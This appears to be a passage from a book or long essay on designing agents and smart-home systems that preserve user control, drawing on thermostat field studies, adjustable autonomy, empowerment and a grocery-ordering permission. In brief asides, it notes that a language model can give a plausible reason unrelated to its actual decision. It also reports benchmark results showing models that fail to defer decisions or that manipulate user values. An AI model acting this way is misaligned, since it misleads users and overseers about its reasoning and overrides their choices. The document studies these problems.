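Yang and Newman suggested letting people mark unusual changes, such as the cooler setting for the pregnant daughter, so that the system would ignore them and learn from the rest. They called this *exception flagging*. They doubted that people would go through a training period for a thermostat or regularly review what it had learned, whereas marking exceptions takes effort only on unusual days. They expected the feature to be easy to build but hard to design well, partly because it wasn't clear when to ask people to look back at past changes.

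In *It is too Hot*, Alan, Shann and colleagues (2016) built something close to this idea, which Yang and Newman hadn't tested. They tried three heating designs in 30 British homes for four weeks, with ten homes per design. The price of heating changed every half hour, between 5p and 35p. Each household received £100, paid for its heating out of that, and kept the rest. In the manual design, people used sliders to set how warm they wanted the house at each price. In the other two, software learned this from the temperatures they chose. All three had a "boost" button that turned the heating on for an hour, but the software didn't learn from its use.

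Households pressed the button between 7 and 18 times on average, depending on the design. Some used it for exceptions, such as unusually cold mornings. But a woman with one of the learning thermostats pressed it because the price had dropped to 5p: "yes, put the heating on, boost it!" Pressing the button kept the software from learning how she responded to price, which was the kind of preference it was supposed to learn. The study can't show whether the button improved the learning, because every home had one.

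A mail agent could offer the choice "just this once" whenever its user corrects it. If Sal turns down Maya's dinner invitation because of an early flight and marks the refusal "just this once", the agent has no reason to turn down the next one. This adds a decision to each correction, and people will sometimes skip it. Suppose that Sal corrects her agent ten times a month, that four of the corrections are exceptions, and that she marks half of those. The agent learns from eight corrections, two of them misleading, instead of from ten with four misleading ones. This is an improvement, but it would still help if the agent later asked her whether she meant a run of refusals to continue.

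### Explaining during use

Most Nest owners wanted to know how the thermostat learned only after a misunderstanding had caused trouble. Yang and Newman therefore proposed *incidental intelligibility*, explaining the system in small pieces while people are doing something they wanted to do anyway. For example, when someone turns the dial, the display might read "Weekday evenings: 20 °C from now on". They would learn what the software had concluded without opening a settings page.

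Alan and colleagues' two learning designs allow a rough comparison. In the *direct* design, each press of a button visibly changed the estimated monthly cost and the planned temperatures. In the *indirect* design, the thermostat held the chosen temperature for an hour and then returned to the learned one. Some people thought the software was learning what temperature they liked at different times of day, when it was actually learning what they would accept at different prices. This mistake was more common with the indirect design. Two doctoral students in computer science who used the indirect design did not explain the learning correctly, while an antiques dealer who used the direct design did.

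The difference comes from interviews with a small number of people, so it is only suggestive. The direct design was easier to understand but more tedious to adjust. Its software treated each press as uncertain evidence of what the person wanted, so one user found that she needed about four presses to move the temperature by half a degree.

The equivalent in an agent would be a line above a refusal it has drafted, such as "You have a 6 a.m. flight on Friday." But a language model can write a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its decision, so the line should point to the calendar entry or the rule that applied.

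### Asking for attention at chosen moments

Yang and Newman's third proposal, *constrained engagement*, is a compromise between constant questions and none. A heating system needs some thoughtful input because only the residents know, for example, that five guests are coming to dinner in an hour. But a home may eventually contain dozens or hundreds of such systems, so residents can give each one very little attention. Yang and Newman thought the Nest had mostly got this right, because its display and energy history made people want to look at it. Their assessment now seems too generous, since most of the owners interviewed a year or more later had stopped looking.

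A recent alternative lets people decide in advance when they want to hear from the system. Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, using a text editor built at Google DeepMind and Cornell University. Users created AI "partners" and gave each a role, such as finding evidence. They chose which events should make the software check whether to step in: a long pause, the end of a sentence, or a selection of text. They also described in their own words when help would be relevant, for example when a claim lacked support.

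When the conditions were met, a small tag appeared beside the text and faded after 15 seconds. Clicking the tag opened a suggestion phrased as a question. The writer could ask the partner to edit the text, then accept or revert the edit.

Sixteen employees of a large software company used the editor for a week and created 54 partners. They ignored 58 per cent of the 1,100 tags that appeared, opened 20 per cent without asking for an edit, and asked for an edit on the other 22 per cent. They accepted 84 per cent of the text these requests produced. Although they ignored most of the tags, they rated the support 8.1 out of 10 for helpfulness. Tags appeared about once for every minute of writing, which would be very disruptive if each one needed an answer, but they fade and are easy to ignore.

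The events alone did not reliably show when people wanted help. Writers ignored 64 per cent of the tags that followed a pause, since a pause can mean that someone is stuck or thinking, but only 35 per cent of those that followed a selection of text. Each suggestion began with a statement of what the writer seemed to be doing, which is a form of incidental intelligibility. One participant said this gave him confidence that the suggestion would be relevant, but another found it unnecessary because she already knew what she was writing.

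The main drawback was that people had to predict where they would need help, and they used 35 of the 54 partners in only one writing session each. If people stopped using their rules for a mail agent as quickly, few would keep writing them. Some participants also worried that they would always click the edit button if every suggestion had one. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that these partners worked better than an ordinary chat window, and its participants already used AI for writing daily or weekly.

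Jung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) offer a more general model in *When Should an AI Act?*. LG Electronics sponsored the work. They separate the *scene*, which an observer can describe, from the *context*, what the situation means to the person in it. For instance, a woman listening to music on the bus after work may be trying to recover from a stressful day, but an agent can't tell that from the scene alone. The model also includes factors that make an action more or less likely, such as motivation and ability.

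Jung and colleagues derive five principles from this: fit the help to what the person is doing, consider the context, choose the right moment, adjust how strongly to intervene, and let people defer, reject or change what the agent proposes. These are sensible, but they acknowledge that nobody has yet validated the model empirically. It also leaves open how an agent would discover the context. One practical answer is to have users write the conditions themselves, as in the writing study.

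### Offering alternatives

There is better evidence for ThermoCoach, a system for scheduling home thermostats, because its designers compared it with other approaches in people's homes. It monitored when residents were home, worked out schedules that would waste less energy, and emailed them the schedules. *How Does Eco-Coaching Help to Save Energy?* (Yang, Pisharoty and colleagues, 2016) describes how people used it during a 12-week trial in the summer of 2014.

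All 36 households in the study received a Nest thermostat and its monthly energy reports. One group programmed the thermostat by hand, and another used Auto-Schedule and Auto-Away. The third, with 13 homes, also programmed by hand but received ThermoCoach's email in August. The email showed their current schedule beside three alternatives, with estimated savings of 5, 7 and 10 per cent and a warning about comfort, ranging from "Barely change" to "Will decrease". Residents could activate a schedule with one click, edit it first, or do nothing and keep their old one.

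The ThermoCoach group saved 4.7 per cent more energy than the manual group and 12.4 per cent more than the automated one. The comparison with the manual group is more useful because those two groups differed only in the recommendations, while the gap with the automated group also reflects how badly the automation did.

Eight of the 13 homes adopted a new schedule. Across all three groups, 15 homes had been keeping one temperature all day. All six of those in the ThermoCoach group began letting the house get warmer at certain times, while none of the other nine did, which is the clearest sign that the emails mattered. If the emails had made no difference and six of the 15 homes had changed at random, the probability that they would be exactly those six is 1 in 5,005. But the groups were small, made up mostly of highly educated people, and studied during only part of one summer, so the size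 of the energy saving is much less certain than the fact that people responded.

People liked having a choice. One woman picked the most comfortable alternative because her injured husband had to stay at home. A man who had grown up believing that a constant temperature was most efficient tried the same option as a safe experiment. Four homes edited a schedule before accepting it, one of them because of a fish tank. The five homes that declined had various reasons: some suggested temperatures were as high as 88°F (31°C), ThermoCoach did not account for pets, and two people were too busy.

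People who approved a schedule at the start didn't always know what they had approved. A woman called Liz accepted a schedule that let the house reach 83°F (28°C), then kept turning the temperature down without realising that the schedule was the cause. She found out in the final interview and suggested that repeated overrides should prompt a new recommendation. Another household chose the most economical schedule, and nobody noticed that an error had stopped it from taking effect.

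The menu also reflected the designers' aim, since all three alternatives saved energy. Someone who wanted a cooler house could keep the old schedule or edit one, but ThermoCoach didn't suggest a cooler schedule. An agent could use the same format to offer Sal three ways of handling her newsletters or monthly bills, with the likely effects of each. She would need to know who had chosen the three, especially if sellers could pay to be included. The agent should also report the results afterwards. One ThermoCoach user said he wouldn't believe a promised 10 per cent saving until he saw figures from his own home.

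### Adjusting how much the system does by itself

With *adjustable autonomy*, the user decides how much the system may do without them and can change this later. Vic Callaghan's group at the University of Essex studied the idea for smart homes. Ball and Callaghan (2011), in *Perceptions of Autonomy*, surveyed 159 people online about who should create the rules for different systems in a home. The answers, excluding the few people who didn't know, were:

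| System | User writes rules alone | User writes, software suggests | Software writes, user confirms | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 13% | 29% | 36% | 20% |
| Heating | 13% | 30% | 39% | 16% |
| Entertainment | 28% | 37% | 25% | 11% |
| Security | 13% | 29% | 33% | 24% |
| Energy use | 3% | 28% | 39% | 28% |

No arrangement won a majority for any system, which is a good argument for letting people choose. The answers also depended on the question. Respondents rated writing all the rules themselves as the most useful of the four arrangements in general, but chose it least often overall when they considered particular systems. They were mostly young, educated and heavy computer users, and had never lived in the homes they were asked to imagine.

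*Explorations of Autonomy* (Ball and Callaghan, 2012) describes a working version in a two-bedroom test flat. Its software gave each learned rule a confidence score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a rule needs a score of 0.9 to take effect. At full autonomy, the software could raise a rule's score to 0.9 by itself. At the next level down, it could raise the score only to 0.75, and the rest had to come from the user's approval. Participants worried much less about control at this level because the software "put it in writing first", though some expected its requests for approval to become annoying. They were fairly relaxed about lights but not about curtains, which might open at an embarrassing moment. Many also wanted to reduce the software's autonomy when they had visitors.

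The scores of learned rules fell slowly over time, so a rule that stopped being used would eventually lapse. This was an early mechanism similar to an expiry date for permissions. But a rule's score rose whenever it took effect, so the software could strengthen a rule that people merely tolerated. Rules that users had written themselves never lapsed. An agent that spends money needs stricter limits on both learned and user-written rules.

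These trials took place in a test flat, but Alan and colleagues summarise two field trials of an agent that chose electricity tariffs. Users could switch it between manual, semi-autonomous and fully autonomous modes at any time. In the first trial, ten people used it for 12 days and were willing to delegate some decisions but wanted to stay in control. In the second, 12 people used it for six weeks and took responsibility for bad outcomes when they could flexibly adjust the agent's level of autonomy. This may be a sign of real control, but it could also suit a company that wants its customers to blame themselves, so a record of what the agent did in each mode is worth keeping.

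### Rewarding an assistant for keeping options open

All of these designs add controls around the assistant's goal without changing it. Another approach is to train the assistant on a different goal, by rewarding it for increasing a person's ability to bring about whatever they choose, instead of having it guess what they want and try to bring that about.

*Empowerment* is a measure of that ability. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, describe it as the mutual information between an agent's actions and future states of the environment. Here the "agent" whose actions count is the person. In its standard form, the definition is:

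E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s), where I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

In this formula, s is the present situation, A is the person's action, S′ is the later situation, and p(a) is a way of choosing among the possible actions. H measures uncertainty in bits. Empowerment is the most that knowing the person's action could reduce uncertainty about what happens next. It is zero if every action leads to the same result.

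Suppose Sal can do any of four things on Thursday evening: have dinner with Maya, go for drinks with colleagues, work, or sleep. If she can reliably bring about each of them, her empowerment is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If her assistant turns Maya down, three options remain and her empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the assistant instead drafts both an acceptance and a refusal for her to choose from, her empowerment stays at 2 bits. An assistant trained on this measure would have a reason to leave the invitation open without needing to estimate how tired she is.

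The measure also depends on how much control the person actually has. A switch that always works lets a person choose between two outcomes, which provides 1 bit. A switch that produces the wrong outcome one time in ten provides only about 0.53 bits, and one that is wrong half the time provides none. Reassuring Sal about a broken cancel button would therefore not increase the assistant's reward.

Empowerment counts differences that people don't care about. A lamp with 16 colours offers 4 bits, while the choice to lock or unlock a door offers one. If an assistant using this measure could preserve only one of these choices, it would preserve the choice of lamp colour. Designers can restrict the measure to outcomes that matter, but then they need to know what matters to the person, which the approach was meant to make unnecessary.

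Another problem is that getting anything done closes off alternatives. Buying a train ticket to Lisbon leaves Sal with less money and a fixed date, so an assistant that looks only an hour ahead may keep putting off the purchase. If the assistant looks a month ahead, the ticket may increase her empowerment because it gets her to Lisbon. The designer's choice of time horizon can therefore reverse the assistant's behaviour.

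Some people also want fewer options, like the smoker who tells her assistant not to order cigarettes even if she asks. And increasing one person's empowerment can reduce another's, as it would if the assistant gave Sal sole control of the heating she shares with her partner. Empowerment therefore seems more useful for discouraging an assistant from closing off options than as its only goal.

### Testing whether assistants support agency

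Sturgeon and colleagues tested assistants more directly. HumanAgencyBench covers six kinds of behaviour that they consider supportive of human agency, with 500 simulated requests for each. A language model marks every reply by deducting points from ten. The average scores for 25 models were:

| Behaviour | What happens in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request lacks crucial information | 24.2% |
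| Avoid value manipulation | The user puts an unusual value ahead of, say, money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A message contains one false claim | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | The user wants the model to make a major life decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | The user wants guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | The user proposes a close personal or professional relationship | 33.0% |

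Models improved at asking questions. Twelve of the older models scored below 10 per cent, while the four newest, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62 and 81 per cent. But models did not generally improve with each generation. Versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90 per cent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models scored only 12 to 24 per cent. Anthropic's models were the most supportive overall but the worst at respecting unusual values, scoring 25.1 per cent. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the scores are a poor guide to current assistants, but they do show that a new version can lack a behaviour that users of the previous one relied on.

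The marking seems reasonably sound. On a sample of 900 replies, the marking model agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with one another. The meaning of the scores is more debatable. In the tests of important decisions, the user explicitly asks the model to decide, so a refusal may be what Sunstein calls choice-requiring paternalism. Sturgeon and colleagues recognise that some users would prefer lower-scoring assistants, and they warn developers against treating the scores as targets. Each test also covers only a single reply in English, so a good score doesn't show that an assistant would get a repeated task right over several months, such as reordering groceries.

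### A standing permission for groceries

Suppose Sal lets her agent reorder groceries. A bare instruction to "keep the kitchen stocked" would save her the most effort at first, but it sets no spending limit or end date. She could instead give the agent this permission: "Every week for the next 13 weeks, reorder things I have bought at least three times, for up to $60 a week. Send me the list on Thursday evening and place the order at eight on Friday morning unless I cancel it."

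The *spending limit* of $60 a week caps Sal's losses over 13 weeks at 13 × $60 = $780. The limit has to be weekly, because a limit of $60 per order would allow five orders in a day. It doesn't prevent smaller losses. If a shop steers the agent towards brands that add $5 to a $50 weekly order, Sal pays $65 extra over the 13 weeks without reaching the limit.

The *undo period* is the night between the list and the order. It has to come before the purchase because shops rarely take back milk. The wait delays Sal's orders, so the agent needs to ask her separately about anything urgent.

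The *log* is the list itself, with a record of earlier orders and the reason for each item. It helps only if she reads it. Suppose each order contains one wrong item, worth $4. If she reads half the lists and spots the mistake four times out of five, about eight wrong items arrive over 13 weeks, costing $31. If the message shows only what has changed since the previous order, she may read nine lists out of ten. Fewer than four wrong items then arrive, costing about $15, provided the mistakes are among the changes. Checking takes her perhaps a minute a week, compared with 20 minutes to do the shopping herself, so she saves about four hours over the 13 weeks.

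The *expiry date* is meant to catch changes that no single order reveals, such as a new diet or a partner moving out. When the permission runs out, the agent stops ordering and Sal may run out of coffee, so it should ask her a week earlier whether to renew, and show her what it spent and which items she removed. The date should be fixed in advance, because if each delivery extended the permission, as each use strengthened a rule in the Essex flat, a permission she never reviewed would continue indefinitely.

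This permission would pass the test for inferred needs, because Sal has knowingly authorised the orders, can find out about them and can withdraw. Exception flagging would still improve it. If her brother comes to stay, she can mark that week's order as an exception so that the agent doesn't keep buying his cereal. If she shares the kitchen with a partner, the partner should also be able to see the list and remove items.

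Studies in people's homes support some parts of this arrangement. The British households used a button that the software didn't learn from, and the ThermoCoach households responded to proposals they were free to ignore. Neither study tested a spending limit, an expiry date or a night to cancel. A trial could give these safeguards to a randomly chosen half of its households and the instruction alone to the rest. After six months, the researchers could ask everyone which of the agent's purchases they would have stopped.
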